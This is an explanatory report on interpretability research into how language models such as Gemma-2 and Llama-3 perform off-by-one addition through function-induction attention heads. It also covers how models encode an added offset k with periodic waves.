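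The task requires a signal that carries the size and direction of the error, because a signal that only marked answers as wrong would be the same for an answer that is one too high and an answer that is two too low. When Ye and colleagues changed the offset, the outputs of several FI heads changed with it, so the size and direction must reach those heads, whether through the PT heads or in some other way.

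A PT head could also contribute by only copying the draft from the "=" to the answer, without comparing anything. The vector at the first answer would then contain both the 3 and the drafted 2, and an FI head could extract the difference between them when it reads that position.

However, plain copying would not show up in the patching results for the first example. The altered answer comes after the first "=", so the vector at that "=" is the same in both runs. A PT head that always copied this vector in full would produce the same output in both runs, and swapping that output would change nothing. If a PT head's output at the first answer differs between the runs, the head must be responding to the answer token, for example by attending more strongly to the "=" when the answer doesn't match the draft. Such a response would register a discrepancy in roughly the sense Ye and colleagues intend.

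From the second example on, a PT head could instead be passing on a prediction that has already shifted. The second "=" comes after an altered answer, so the model may have started to shift its prediction by then, as Llama 3 does after a single example. Swapping the PT heads' outputs at the first answer alone could distinguish these explanations, because nothing before that answer differs between the two runs.

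The order of the layers causes a separate problem, because most FI heads come too early to read from all eight PT heads.

| FI head | PT heads in earlier layers |
|---|---|
| H39.7, H39.12 | all eight |
| H36.7 | H29.5, H31.4, H31.5, H35.9, H35.14 |
| H32.1, H32.6 | H29.5, H31.4, H31.5 |
| H25.13 | none |

The hypothesis cannot explain where H25.13 gets its information, because every PT head comes later. The same is true of H24.9 and H28.6, two weaker heads that fell below the search's 2% threshold but that Ye and colleagues later found to contribute to the +1. These heads may use the answer tokens directly, or feed-forward layers may process the answers first. None of the three has a large effect, so the hypothesis probably leaves only a small part of the +1 unexplained. Still, this gap suggests that the model picks up the altered answers in more than one way.

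### The same layout as an induction head, with different contents

The PT and FI heads are arranged like the two heads of an induction circuit. In both circuits, an earlier head attends to the previous token, and a later head reads from the position where the earlier one wrote. At the final "=", an induction head as Olsson and colleagues define it would attend to the answers 3 and 5, just as the FI heads do, so an attention map alone doesn't distinguish the two kinds of head.

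An induction head would promote the constants 3 and 5 whatever the new sum is, while the function induction (FI) heads together supply f(x) = x + 1, whose result depends on the draft answer at the final "=".

The earlier heads also have different roles. In an induction circuit, the previous-token head affects the later head's keys, which determine where that head attends. Ye and colleagues found the PT heads by patching into the FI heads' values, so the PT heads affect what the FI heads carry forward. Some other part of the model must direct the FI heads' attention to the answers. Swaps between the two prompts probably wouldn't reveal that part, because the answers are in the same places in both.

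In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) found a circuit closer to an ordinary induction head. They studied prompts that give sentences made-up labels, such as "foo" for good experiences and "bar" for bad ones, and then ask for the label of a new sentence. In their account, each label token holds both the label and the class of the sentence before it. When they swapped the two labels throughout a prompt in Qwen3-4B, values at the label tokens carried 86% of the effect. When they instead replaced one example sentence with a sentence of the other class, keys carried about 82% of the effect of that change. So later heads use the keys to find examples that match the new sentence, then copy their labels from the values.

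Off-by-one addition doesn't require this kind of matching, because every example contains the same +1. An FI head can attend to all the answers and average the information at those positions. This may also explain why recording differences would be useful. The average of a 3 and a 5 has no clear connection to 7, but if both positions also record "one more than expected", the average still contains that information.

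More examples would then make the average more reliable, though they might not make the signal much stronger. In one of the heads that Gao and Gao examined, six matching labels received 18% of the attention in total and nine received 19%, so adding labels mostly divided the same attention among more of them. It is unknown whether the FI heads behave the same way.

### What each head contributes to the +1

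To find out what the FI heads write, Ye and colleagues moved the heads' outputs into a much simpler prompt, such as "2=2, 3=", which a model would normally complete by repeating the 3. The test has three steps.

1. Run off-by-one prompts and save one FI head's output at the final "=".
2. Run the simple prompt and add the saved output to the residual stream at its final "=", in the layer the head belongs to.
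3. Record how much the logit of each digit from 0 to 9 changes.

They repeated this with every digit as the last number, x. This gave a 10-by-10 grid of changes for each head, with a row for each input digit and a column for each output digit. If a head had only copied 3 and 5 from its original prompt, it would raise those two digits in every row. A head that contributes to a shift changes digits according to their distance from x, so the pattern moves by one digit from each row to the next.

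Ye and colleagues made these grids for the six FI heads and for three weaker ones, H24.9, H28.6 and H32.4, whose direct effects in the search were between 1% and 2%. The heads write different parts of the function. H39.7 raises x + 1, and H32.1 raises all the digits above x. H24.9 lowers x, and H28.6 lowers x − 1.

Ye and colleagues describe all nine heads in their slides, in a few words each. Six descriptions mention only digits whose scores the head lowers, usually x, x − 1 or both. Two mention only digits whose scores the head raises, and one mentions both kinds. So most of these heads help by making wrong answers, including the ordinary sum, less likely, and few directly promote the right answer.

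The following table uses invented numbers to show how such partial contributions can add up. Only the direction of each effect comes from the experiments. The draft is 6, so x = 6 and the altered answer is 7.

| | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits before the heads act | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| H39.7 raises x + 1 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| H32.1 raises digits above x | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| H24.9 lowers x | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
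| H28.6 lowers x − 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logits afterwards | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

None of these heads alone could change the answer from 6 to 7. H32.1 boosts 8 as much as 7, and H24.9 only makes 6 less likely. Together, they give 7 a lead of two. Without either H39.7 or H24.9, 6 and 7 would tie.

The table also shows a weakness of the search that found these heads. H28.6 lowers 5 in the table but leaves the gap between 6 and 7 unchanged, so a search based on that gap would miss it. In Gemma-2, H28.6 did affect the gap slightly, but not enough to pass the threshold.

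In the real model, the contributions might not add up this neatly, because later layers can change them. Ye and colleagues checked this by adding the outputs of all nine heads to the simple prompt at once, and the combined grid shows the +1 pattern. This is stronger evidence than the individual grids, because the nine outputs together are enough to produce the shift in a prompt with no altered sums.

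If the same saved outputs go into all ten prompts, they favour 4 when x = 3 and 8 when x = 7. Like the function vectors of Todd and colleagues, they therefore can't contain the answer, and later layers must combine them with the x already in the stream. For the two heads in layer 39, only the feed-forward layer in layer 39 and the last two layers can do this.

In Gao and Gao's labelling task, the model divides the work among many heads partly because each head has only a small effect. No single head in Qwen3-4B contributed more than 0.2 to the logit difference between the two labels, while changing the class of the new sentence moved that difference by about 1.3. When Gao and Gao disabled 17 of 20 heads that retrieve labels and made the other three four times as strong, performance recovered only partly, so the disabled heads must also have carried information that the other three lacked.

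Function induction in Gemma-2 seems less evenly spread across heads, because H39.7 alone has a direct effect of −27%. Still, the grids suggest that the information needed to choose the answer is again divided among heads. A much stronger H24.9 could suppress the 6 as much as necessary, but the model would still need other heads to choose 7 over 5 or 8.

### Other offsets and ordinary addition

Ye and colleagues made the same grids with outputs from prompts where the offset k was −2, −1 or 2. The effects of H39.7, H39.12 and H25.13 change with the offset. H32.1 and H24.9 lower x at all of these offsets, which makes sense because the ordinary sum is wrong for any k other than zero. Some of the heads' work therefore only moves the model away from the ordinary sum.

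H25.13 seems to specialise in shifts of two. It has its strongest effect when k is 2 or −2, and when k is 1 or −1 it helps mainly by lowering x. This could be one reason Gemma-2 is usually better at even offsets than odd ones, but nobody has tested the connection. The grids cover only offsets of one and two, so they don't show what the heads write at larger offsets, where the model's accuracy falls.

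The dependence on k distinguishes the FI heads from another kind of head that increments numbers. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes attention heads that turn an item in an ordered series into the next one, such as 1 into 2 or Monday into Tuesday. To identify them, the researchers measured how each head's value and output matrices convert an input token into scores for output tokens. They tested numbers up to 200, days, months and other series, and counted a head as a successor head if it favoured the next item for more than half of the tokens.

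A successor head that attended to the answers 3 and 5 would make 4 and 6 more likely, which doesn't help with 3+3, where the off-by-one answer is 7. Its weights also fix the size of the step, whereas the FI heads' output changes with the offset in the examples. The FI heads could still use some of the same number representations as successor heads, but they don't apply a built-in "next number" operation.

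The FI heads are also active in ordinary addition. When Ye and colleagues took the heads' outputs from prompts with correct sums and added them to "2=2, 3=", the heads still had distinct effects, except for H39.12, which had almost none. Together, the nine heads raised x and lowered x − 1.

Ye and colleagues suggest two explanations for what the heads do in ordinary addition. The heads may sharpen an answer the model has already computed, or they may check it by calculating (x − 1) + 1. In off-by-one addition, the early layers would already have computed the ordinary sum, and the heads would then add one. A simpler possibility is that ordinary addition is the case k = 0, where k is the offset. In both tasks, the heads would then read the offset from the examples and favour the digit that far from the ordinary sum. The ordinary grids are compatible with this, but they don't rule out the other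 two explanations.

This affects how we should read the patching results. When Ye and colleagues replace an FI head's output with its output from the ordinary prompt, they may be adding a push towards 6 as well as removing a push towards 7. The −27% for H39.7 would then measure the difference between two active signals, not how much of the model's answer depends on this head in ordinary use.

### Heads that push against the altered answer

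The consolidation heads are the hardest group to understand. Ye and colleagues applied the same test to their outputs and found that H40.11, H40.12 and H41.4 lower digits other than x, while H41.5 raises them. Together, the four heads raise x and lower x + 1, the opposite of what the FI heads do.

Ye and colleagues interpret this as weighing the two possible answers, since some of the heads favour 6 and others favour 7. They chose the name "consolidation" partly for this reason, and partly because the heads sit in the last two layers and mostly attend to their own position. But they write that they have only a limited understanding of what the heads do and why they emerge. As a group, the heads favour the ordinary sum, so they do more than combine the available information.

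The test may also be poorly suited to consolidation heads. An FI head gathers information from the examples that can still make sense in another prompt. A consolidation head works mostly with what is already at the final "=", such as a 6 and a 7 that compete to be the answer. Its output could mean something different in a prompt where the competing digits are 3 and 4. Disabling one of these heads in the original prompt and recording how the logits of 6 and 7 change would avoid this problem.

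Some heads, called negative heads, work against the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studies them in GPT-2 small, partly with the Mary-and-John task of Wang and colleagues. In that task, some earlier heads promote the right answer, "Mary", and the negative heads push it back down. This opposition depends on what the earlier heads have promoted. When the researchers replaced the signal that the negative heads receive from those earlier heads, the negative heads no longer attended more to "Mary" than to "John". The average difference in attention was then 0.08 for one negative head and 0.0006 for the other.

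The consolidation heads might similarly push down 7 because the FI heads have pushed it up. But negative heads in GPT-2 attend to the earlier word that they suppress, while the consolidation heads attend mainly to the current "=". If they do suppress the FI heads' output, they must read it from the stream at that position. Ye and colleagues connect the puzzle to negative behaviour only in general terms. They cite *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which explains that circuit-finding methods struggle with such heads because components that reduce performance are missed when the search selects for good performance. Ye and colleagues avoided this mistake in their own search by keeping heads with large effects in either direction.

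In the labelling task, Gao and Gao found 24 opposing heads in Qwen3-4B that suppress the label the model saw most recently, and called them brakes. Disabling them nearly tripled the average lead of the correct label, but the model then tended to prefer whichever label came last, because the heads that retrieve labels favour recent examples. The brakes cancel this bias, but they also reduce the correct label's lead. The consolidation heads could have a similar benefit in ordinary text, where a wrong sum is more often a mistake than a rule, but no experiment has tested this.

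A smaller puzzle is that the PT heads have mixed effects. Ye and colleagues averaged each head's output over the example answers in off-by-one prompts and added the average at the example answer in "2=2, 3=". For example, H35.14 raises x + 1 and lowers x − 1, as the hypothesis predicts, but its effect is very small. H38.7 raises x + 1, x + 2, x − 1 and x − 2, so it favours digits near x without indicating a direction.

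Ye and colleagues had not expected the PT heads to raise x − 1. They think the cause may be the change of task or the information lost by averaging over different answers. Both explanations are plausible. A PT head's record for "1+1=3" may depend on the particular digits 2 and 3 as well as on the difference between them, and averaging it with the record for "2+2=5" would blur those digits. The test also puts a sign of an unexpected answer next to a 2 that the model should predict. The PT grids are therefore weaker evidence about what the PT heads record than the FI grids are about the +1.

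Some neighbouring heads have opposing effects: the PT heads H38.6 and H38.7, the PT heads H31.4 and H31.5, and the consolidation heads H41.4 and H41.5. The heads in each pair belong to the same group in Gemma-2's grouped-query attention, in which small groups of heads share keys and values to save memory but have separate queries and output matrices. The two heads therefore start from the same information at every position, but training can give them output matrices that push the logits in opposite directions. Ye and colleagues suggest that this arrangement may help the model hedge between answers. If so, models in which every head has its own keys and values should have fewer of these pairs.

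## How complete is this explanation, and does it hold in other models?

Ye and colleagues tested the explanation directly by disabling, or ablating, the six function induction (FI) heads in Gemma-2. They gave the model off-by-one prompts with sixteen examples and replaced the heads' outputs with those from the matching ordinary prompts. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads changed very little.

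Ye and colleagues got the same 0% and 100% when they set the six heads' outputs to zero, and again when they replaced them with averages from 100 ordinary prompts. Outputs from an ordinary prompt may themselves push the model towards 6, but zeros add nothing to the residual stream, so the result doesn't depend on such a push. The test with zeros also shows that Gemma-2 can add one-digit numbers without these heads, even if they normally contribute to ordinary addition.

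The ordinary sums matter as much as the lost off-by-one answers because they show that the ablation didn't simply damage the model. Some circuits fail this kind of check because they affect performance but aren't specific to their tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used two automated methods to find circuits for six tasks in five models. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more, depending on the method, than removing another task's circuit did.

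A plausible set of heads can fail the comparison with random heads. When Gao and Gao disabled six heads that they had identified as writing a sentence's class into its label, the effect was no larger than when they disabled six random heads from the same layers. Ye and colleagues report only one random set for Gemma-2 and don't say which layers it came from, whereas *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its circuits with 100 random sets of connections. More random sets would make the test stricter, but they are unlikely to close a gap of 86 points.

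Removing the eight previous-token (PT) heads also restored ordinary addition almost completely, on both off-by-one and off-by-two prompts. H25.13, the FI head that comes before every PT head, would still have received its usual input, so it can't produce the off-by-one or off-by-two answers alone. Like the earlier swaps, though, this test doesn't show what the PT heads record.

### How much of the behaviour the 18 heads recover

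Wang and colleagues judged their GPT-2 circuit by three criteria, which Ye and colleagues adapted to off-by-one addition:

- Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone matches the full model.
- Completeness is whether the circuit and the full model change in the same way when they lose the same heads.
- Minimality is whether every head in the circuit is needed.

To measure faithfulness, they left the 18 heads running on the off-by-one prompt and knocked out the others, which in their main experiments means using outputs from the ordinary prompt. The circuit's F, the ordinary answer's logit minus the altered one's, was 0.56. The full model's F is 7.17 on ordinary prompts and −1.26 on off-by-one prompts, so the circuit recovers this share of the shift:

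(7.17 − 0.56) / (7.17 + 1.26) = 78.4%

This is most of the shift, but not enough to change the answer. With F at 0.56, the circuit still makes 6 about 1.75 times as probable as 7 on average. It would have to recover just over 85% of the shift before 7 became more probable.

The score also depends on how the other heads are ablated. According to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that faithfulness scores can change substantially with the ablation method. Here, replacing the other heads' outputs with those from the ordinary prompt favours the circuit, because those heads still support ordinary addition and the circuit only has to supply the extra step. This method is suitable for explaining the +1, but the 78.4% score does not measure how well the 18 heads can do the whole task.

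The completeness test mainly checks for backup heads outside the circuit. If such heads could take over, removing the main heads would disable the circuit but not the full model. Ye and colleagues removed many sets of heads from both, and the full model usually stayed slightly closer to the altered answer than the circuit did. They call the circuit "partially complete". When they removed all the FI heads or all the PT heads, both the circuit and the full model went back to ordinary addition, so nothing outside the circuit can replace either group.

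To test minimality, the researchers hand-picked a set of heads to remove first for each of the 18 heads, then measured how much difference the head itself made. The effect was above 2% for every head. This shows each head matters in some reduced version of the circuit, but a smaller circuit might still do just as well. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that even when removing any single component breaks a circuit, removing several together may leave it working.

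### Heads that the first search missed

Ye and colleagues looked for the missing part by adding each head outside the circuit in turn and recalculating the faithfulness score. Seven heads changed the score by more than 1.5 percentage points. The table also gives r, each head's direct effect on the output, which is negative when the head directly supports the +1.

| Head | Change in faithfulness (points) | Direct effect r | Attention pattern |
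|---|---|---|---|
| H37.6 | +3.13 | +0.88% | like an FI head |
| H38.8 | +2.33 | +0.55% | like a consolidation head |
| H40.0 | +2.29 | −1.26% | fits no group |
| H37.4 | +1.96 | +0.39% | fits no group |
| H24.9 | +1.86 | +1.64% | like an FI head |
| H32.4 | +1.67 | +1.29% | like an FI head |
| H36.6 | −3.44 | −1.15% | like an FI head |

Adding the first six heads raises the score to 89%, which corresponds to an F of about −0.33, so the circuit now ranks 7 above 6. Also adding H36.6 lowers the score to 82%, and the circuit again ranks 6 above 7, by a small margin.

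The 82% is arguably the fairer figure, because faithfulness is supposed to measure how closely a circuit matches the full model, and the full model contains H36.6. Leaving out a head because it works against the others raises the score but makes the description less complete. The heads also interact, since H36.6 lowers the score by 3.44 points when added alone but by about seven when added after the other six.

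The signs in the table may explain why the first search missed these heads. Five of the six helpful heads have a positive r, so their direct effect works against the +1, yet including them brings the circuit closer to the +1. H36.6 has the opposite combination. If the signs follow the definition of r, these heads must act mostly through other components, and a search that starts from direct effects is poorly suited to finding them.

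The two heads that fit no group are harder to explain. At an "=", H40.0 attends to its own position on ordinary prompts but not on off-by-one prompts, and Ye and colleagues think this weakens the ordinary answer. H37.4 attends to the "=" tokens of earlier examples instead of their answers. They suggest it retrieves a consolidation signal from those examples. But the four consolidation heads are in layers 40 and 41, and a head in layer 37 can't read the output of later layers, even at earlier positions. H37.4 may instead pick up predictions that had already begun to shift after the first altered answer. That would be a second way for the examples to influence the result, one that the function induction hypothesis doesn't include.

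The explanation may be missing more heads, because adding heads one at a time can overlook those that matter only in combination. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well different rankings identify the known backup heads in GPT-2 small, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rankings based on removing single heads scored between 0.60 and 0.75, while a method that accounts for other removals scored at least 0.94.

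### The same circuit in three other models

Ye and colleagues repeated the search in Llama-3 (8B), Mistral-v0.1 (7B) and Llama-2 (7B), and found all three groups of heads in each. The table gives the number of heads, with their layers (numbered from zero) in brackets.

| Model | Layers in total | PT heads | FI heads | Consolidation heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 42 | 8 (29–38) | 6 (25–39) | 4 (40–41) |
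| Llama-3 | 32 | 5 (21–24) | 3 (23–26) | 7 (28–31) |
| Mistral | 32 | 3 (29) | 7 (30–31) | 2 (31) |
| Llama-2 | 32 | 7 (27–30) | 6 (29–31) | 3 (30–31) |

All three models reverted to ordinary addition when the FI heads were disabled. The heads again supply different parts of the function. In Llama-3, H23.13 and H23.15 raise both x − 1 and x + 1, which moves the answer away from the ordinary sum without setting a direction. H26.2 provides the direction by raising x + 1 and sometimes x + 2. Gao and Gao's labelling circuit similarly performs the same computation in three models, with different heads in each role.

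Of the four models, only Gemma-2 has the problem seen with H25.13. In the other three, the replication found at least one PT head in a layer before every FI head, so the proposed route from PT heads to FI heads is possible for all of their FI heads.

The consolidation heads replicate less well. Mistral's two have weaker effects and also attend to tokens other than the current one. In Llama-2, H30.3 is classified as both an FI head and a consolidation head, so the two groups overlap.

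Llama-2 is the weakest case. Its FI heads together produce something closer to x + 2 than x + 1, and its accuracy on one-digit off-by-one addition is only 6%. Ye and colleagues suggest that the heads may not be fully formed, which would explain both results. Because accuracy is already so low, ablating the heads can't lower it much, so the return of ordinary answers is more informative than the loss of off-by-one answers. One of Llama-2's PT heads also attends to the "=" of a different example. The model seems to contain a rough version of the circuit that doesn't produce a working ability.

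One team found all four circuits using one method, path patching, and the choice of method can greatly affect the result. When Li and Subramani applied two methods to the same task, the two circuits had an average of only 23% of their combined components in common. Circuits that one of those methods found for two different tasks had 56% in common. For Gemma-2, ordinary activation patching provides some support, since it also highlighted five of the six FI heads and four of the eight PT heads. But path patching extends activation patching, so this check is only partly independent.

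### Could the heads be copying after all?

Ye and colleagues state the rule against repeated answers for their evaluation on numbers from 0 to 999. They don't say whether they also applied it to the one-digit prompts they used to find and test the circuits in Gemma-2, Mistral and Llama-2. The one-digit example they print follows the rule, but the others may not.

Swapping a head's outputs between paired prompts can't distinguish copying from function induction if the final answer already appears in an earlier example. Suppose an off-by-one prompt contains 2+4=7 and ends with 3+3=, while the matching ordinary prompt contains 2+4=6. A head that only copies would promote 7 in the first prompt and 6 in the second. Replacing its output in the off-by-one prompt with its output from the ordinary prompt would therefore change the answer from 7 to 6, just as it would for a head that supplies the +1.

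Two other results make it unlikely that copying explains the whole effect. In simple prompts such as "2=2, 3=", the digits that the FI heads favoured shifted with the input, which would not happen if the heads were only copying. Ye and colleagues also used numbers up to 999, where repeated answers are rare, both to find Llama-3's circuit and to test it. Copying may still have affected the size of individual heads' effects, especially in Gemma-2 and Mistral, which do better when the answer is available to copy.

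The number of examples is a smaller concern. The search in Gemma-2 used four examples per prompt, which give an accuracy of only 33%, but ablations with sixteen examples confirmed that the heads matter. The more likely problem is that the search missed heads that become important only with more examples, which could account for some of the missing 22% of the shift.

### The missing feed-forward layers

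Ye and colleagues traced only attention heads, which leaves out the feed-forward layers that Mistral needs for this task. All seven of Mistral's FI heads are in the last two layers, so only the feed-forward layers there and the last layer's attention heads can combine their signal with the ordinary sum. For H31.2, which is in the last layer, only the final feed-forward layer can do this. A full account of how the +1 changes a 6 into a 7 therefore has to include the feed-forward layers.

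Studies of other tasks also find large effects from feed-forward layers. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) separately removed the strongest induction head in small language models and the feed-forward layer beside it. Removing the feed-forward layer harmed copying about as much as removing the head, or more. In the smallest model, the copying score changed by 2.16 when the feed-forward layer was removed and by 1.41 when the head was removed. In two versions of Gemma-2 with 2 billion parameters, feed-forward layers made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits that one of Li and Subramani's methods found. However, those circuits include whatever a task depends on, while the off-by-one search looked only for heads that respond to altered answers.

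According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), replacing activations with averages gives more complete circuits than patching, because patching can miss essential parts that do the same thing in both prompts of a pair. Ye and colleagues used averages to check the FI heads, but not to search for the rest of the circuit.

### Does resembling an induction head make a head important?

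The function induction hypothesis relies partly on the circuit's resemblance to an induction circuit. Recent work shows that resembling an induction head is weak evidence that a head matters. *Solution or Skeleton?* (2026) studied how three code models respond to a neighbouring function that is either finished or left as a stub. Each head's influence on this response was almost unrelated to how strongly it behaved like an induction head, with rank correlations of 0.13, 0.04 and −0.01. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), removing function-vector heads harmed few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did in all three models tested.

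In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tested the link between induction-like activity and learning from examples. They trained models with up to 1 billion parameters, adding short repeated sequences of random tokens to the training text of some. In the smaller models, the added sequences made induction-like activity appear in earlier layers, but the models did not become reliably better at learning from examples.

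Sabry and Belz also removed the strongest induction heads from every layer. In models with 130 million parameters, this reduced the score on function-style tasks by 22.6% when the model was trained only on ordinary text, but by only 4.9% when its training included the repeated sequences. The repeated sequences encouraged heads that were easy to detect but less necessary for these tasks. The measurements are noisy, since removing random heads from the model trained only on ordinary text raised its score by 17%. Sabry and Belz caution that their sequences were very simple and replaced some of the natural text, and that larger models may behave differently.

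Induction heads can still be essential when the task is close to copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on synthetic token sequences when their induction heads were removed. A model with 3 billion parameters also got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing random heads had little effect on any of the three models.

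For off-by-one addition, these findings cast more doubt on what the heads do than on whether they matter. Ye and colleagues selected the heads by their effect on the answer before examining where the heads attended, and the ablations don't rely on attention patterns. But the resemblance influences how they interpret the heads, particularly the PT heads.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge many of the gaps. They write that the circuit "does not perfectly satisfy the faithfulness and completeness criteria", and explain that faithfulness, completeness and minimality are hard to achieve together. For example, adding heads can make a circuit more faithful but less minimal. They suggest examining the feed-forward layers and the heads' query, key, value and output matrices next.

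The researchers also limit their claim to "a case of" function induction, in tasks whose second step involves a shift. They expect the idea could apply to other kinds of function, but leave open whether one shared circuit or several specialised ones would carry out these functions.

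## How does a model encode which number to add?

The FI heads' outputs change with the offset, so they must carry some information about which number to add. Ye and colleagues' digit grids show how this information affects the answer, but not what form it takes inside the model. In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied that form using a simpler, one-step task called add-k. Given "5→8, 1→4, 2→", the model has to infer from the examples that k is 3, then add it to 2.

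The main model is Llama-3-8B-instruct, a version of Llama-3 that Meta trained further to act as an assistant. The inputs range from 1 to 100 and k ranges from 1 to 30. With five examples, the model gets 87% of the answers right.

Add-k suits this question because the final input reveals nothing about k. In many other tests, the input alone suggests the task. For example, a model that sees only "iPhone 5 →" might well guess that it should name the company. Add-k also provides thirty tasks that differ only in k, so consistent differences between their function vectors should reflect k.

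### Finding the heads that carry k

In the shuffled-label test that Todd and colleagues used to select function-vector (FV) heads, each head gets its own score: the average rise in the probability of the correct answer when that head alone is restored. This can misjudge heads that are useful mainly in combination. Hu and colleagues therefore searched for a good combination directly. For each k, they averaged the output of all 1,024 heads over prompts with five examples. They gave each head a weight between 0 and 1, added up the weighted averages, and inserted the sum about a third of the way through the model on prompts without examples, such as "2→". They then adjusted the weights to minimise this quantity:

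prediction error + 0.05 × (sum of the weights)

The second term makes the search sparse by pushing a head's weight to zero unless the head reduces the error enough to outweigh that term. Hu and colleagues fitted the weights on 25 values of k and kept five for testing. On those five, the weighted vectors reached 87% accuracy, compared with 92% for real examples, so the weights also work for values of k not used in the search.

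The search gave 33 heads a weight above 0.2 and all the others less than 0.01. The unweighted sum of these 33 heads' outputs gave 85% accuracy on prompts without examples. The top 33 heads by the older method gave only 31%, although the two lists share 13 heads. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method, because its search optimises almost the same thing that the test measures.

Most of the 33 heads don't need to carry k. Hu and colleagues suspected that many of them convey only the format, such as that the answer should be a number. To check, they replaced a head's average for one k with its average over all thirty values, which keeps the format but removes information about k. When they did this to every selected head outside layers 13 and 15, accuracy was still 83%.

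Three of the remaining eleven heads, H13.6, H15.1 and H15.2, are enough to specify k. Accuracy is 79% when only these three carry k and the other thirty supply their overall averages, though that accuracy also depends on what the other thirty contribute.

Each of the three heads seems to encode k fairly completely, but too weakly to determine the answer alone. With H15.2 as the only head carrying k, accuracy was 21%, but it rose to 85% when Hu and colleagues multiplied the head's output by six. H15.1 reached 83% and H13.6 reached 66% when multiplied by five. No other head in the two layers exceeded 19% at any strength. In off-by-one addition, the FI heads instead supply different parts of the function, though Ye and colleagues did not test whether amplifying one FI head could produce the whole +1.

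Hu and colleagues also removed the information about k from the three heads while the model was reading five real examples. Accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. When they did the same to 20 random sets of three other heads from the 33, accuracy stayed at 86% or more in 95% of cases. The three heads clearly matter, but other parts of the model must also convey k, because 43% is far above the roughly 3% that a model would get by guessing k at random. By comparison, disabling the six FI heads in Gemma-2 eliminated all correct off-by-one answers.

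### Six coordinates for one number

Before the output matrix is applied, each head's output is a vector of 128 numbers. Hu and colleagues had thirty of these vectors per head, one for each k, and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which they varied most. Six directions accounted for 97% of the variation. When they kept just these six in each of the three heads, accuracy fell only from 79% to 76%.

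They then looked at how a head's position along these directions changes with k. Several of the coordinates rise and fall repeatedly as k increases. After recombining the six directions, Hu and colleagues could describe them as six waves, each roughly of this form:

coordinate = cos(2πk/T + phase)

T is the period, the amount by which k must increase before the wave repeats. The six periods are 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. The period-2 wave has one value for even k and another for odd k. Since 2, 5 and 10 divide 10, adding 10 to k leaves the first four coordinates unchanged, so they depend only on its units digit. The waves with periods 25 and 50 change slowly and indicate the approximate size of k, including its tens digit.

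The table shows this for three values of k. It uses plain cosines and one sine. The waves in the model have fitted phases, so the model's coordinates differ from those in the table but follow the same pattern.

| Wave | k = 7 | k = 17 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Period 5 | −0.81 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| Period 10, cosine | −0.31 | −0.31 | 0.31 |
| Period 10, sine | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.95 |
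| Period 25 | −0.19 | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| Period 50 | 0.64 | −0.54 | 0.54 |

The numbers 7 and 17 have the same first four coordinates and differ only in the last two, while 7 and 8 differ in two of the first four even though they are close in size. No single coordinate is enough to identify a number. In this example, the period-25 wave has the same value for 8 and 17, and only the other waves distinguish them.

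If the two period-10 waves are out of phase, they are enough to determine the units digit, because together they place k at one of ten points on a circle. Neighbouring digits such as 7 and 8 are close together on that circle, but the period-2 wave puts them at opposite extremes, which may make them easier for later layers to distinguish.

Hu and colleagues tested the code by changing H15.2's output vectors. When they kept only the units part, the model usually got the last digit right even when the whole answer was wrong. When they removed that part, the last digit was often wrong, and these errors accounted for nearly all the wrong answers. Removing the period-2 direction alone did little harm, even to the model's accuracy on parity (whether the answer is odd or even). They suggest this may be because a random guess at parity is correct half the time. Another possible reason is that the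 period-10 waves also determine whether k is odd or even.

The same code appears in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, where the base and instruct versions rely on the same three heads in layer 14. The code only partly fits Qwen-2.5 (7B). Three heads in layer 21 give 29% accuracy, compared with 91% for real examples, and only one of them follows the waves. The other two behave differently for k from 1 to 10, 11 to 20 and 21 to 30. Hu and colleagues think this is because Qwen splits numbers into digits.

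A few directions may be enough to encode other kinds of task too. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* that when tasks vary in only a few respects, the recoverable information about the task should concentrate in a small part of the activation space. They add that finding this part does not reveal the full circuit.

### The same kind of code in ordinary addition

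Language models also appear to use waves to store whole numbers when they do ordinary addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They describe each number a with nine values: a itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a helix because, as a increases, the cosine and sine pairs trace circles while a itself moves along a line.

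One test of whether GPT-J uses this structure replaces its internal representation of a number with the fitted helix. In a prompt containing a different number, inserting the original number's real activations raised the correct answer's logit by up to 8.34, and inserting the helix raised it by up to 7.21. A polynomial curve with the same number of terms raised it by at most 3.09. The helix worked less well on some other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5, so it probably doesn't capture everything the model represents about numbers.

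With this code, a model can add by rotation, which Kantamneni and Tegmark call the Clock algorithm. On a dial with ten positions, 7 is seven tenths of a turn and 8 is eight tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which ends at 5, the last digit of 15. The corresponding formula for any period T is:

cos(2π(a+b)/T) = cos(2πa/T) × cos(2πb/T) − sin(2πa/T) × sin(2πb/T)

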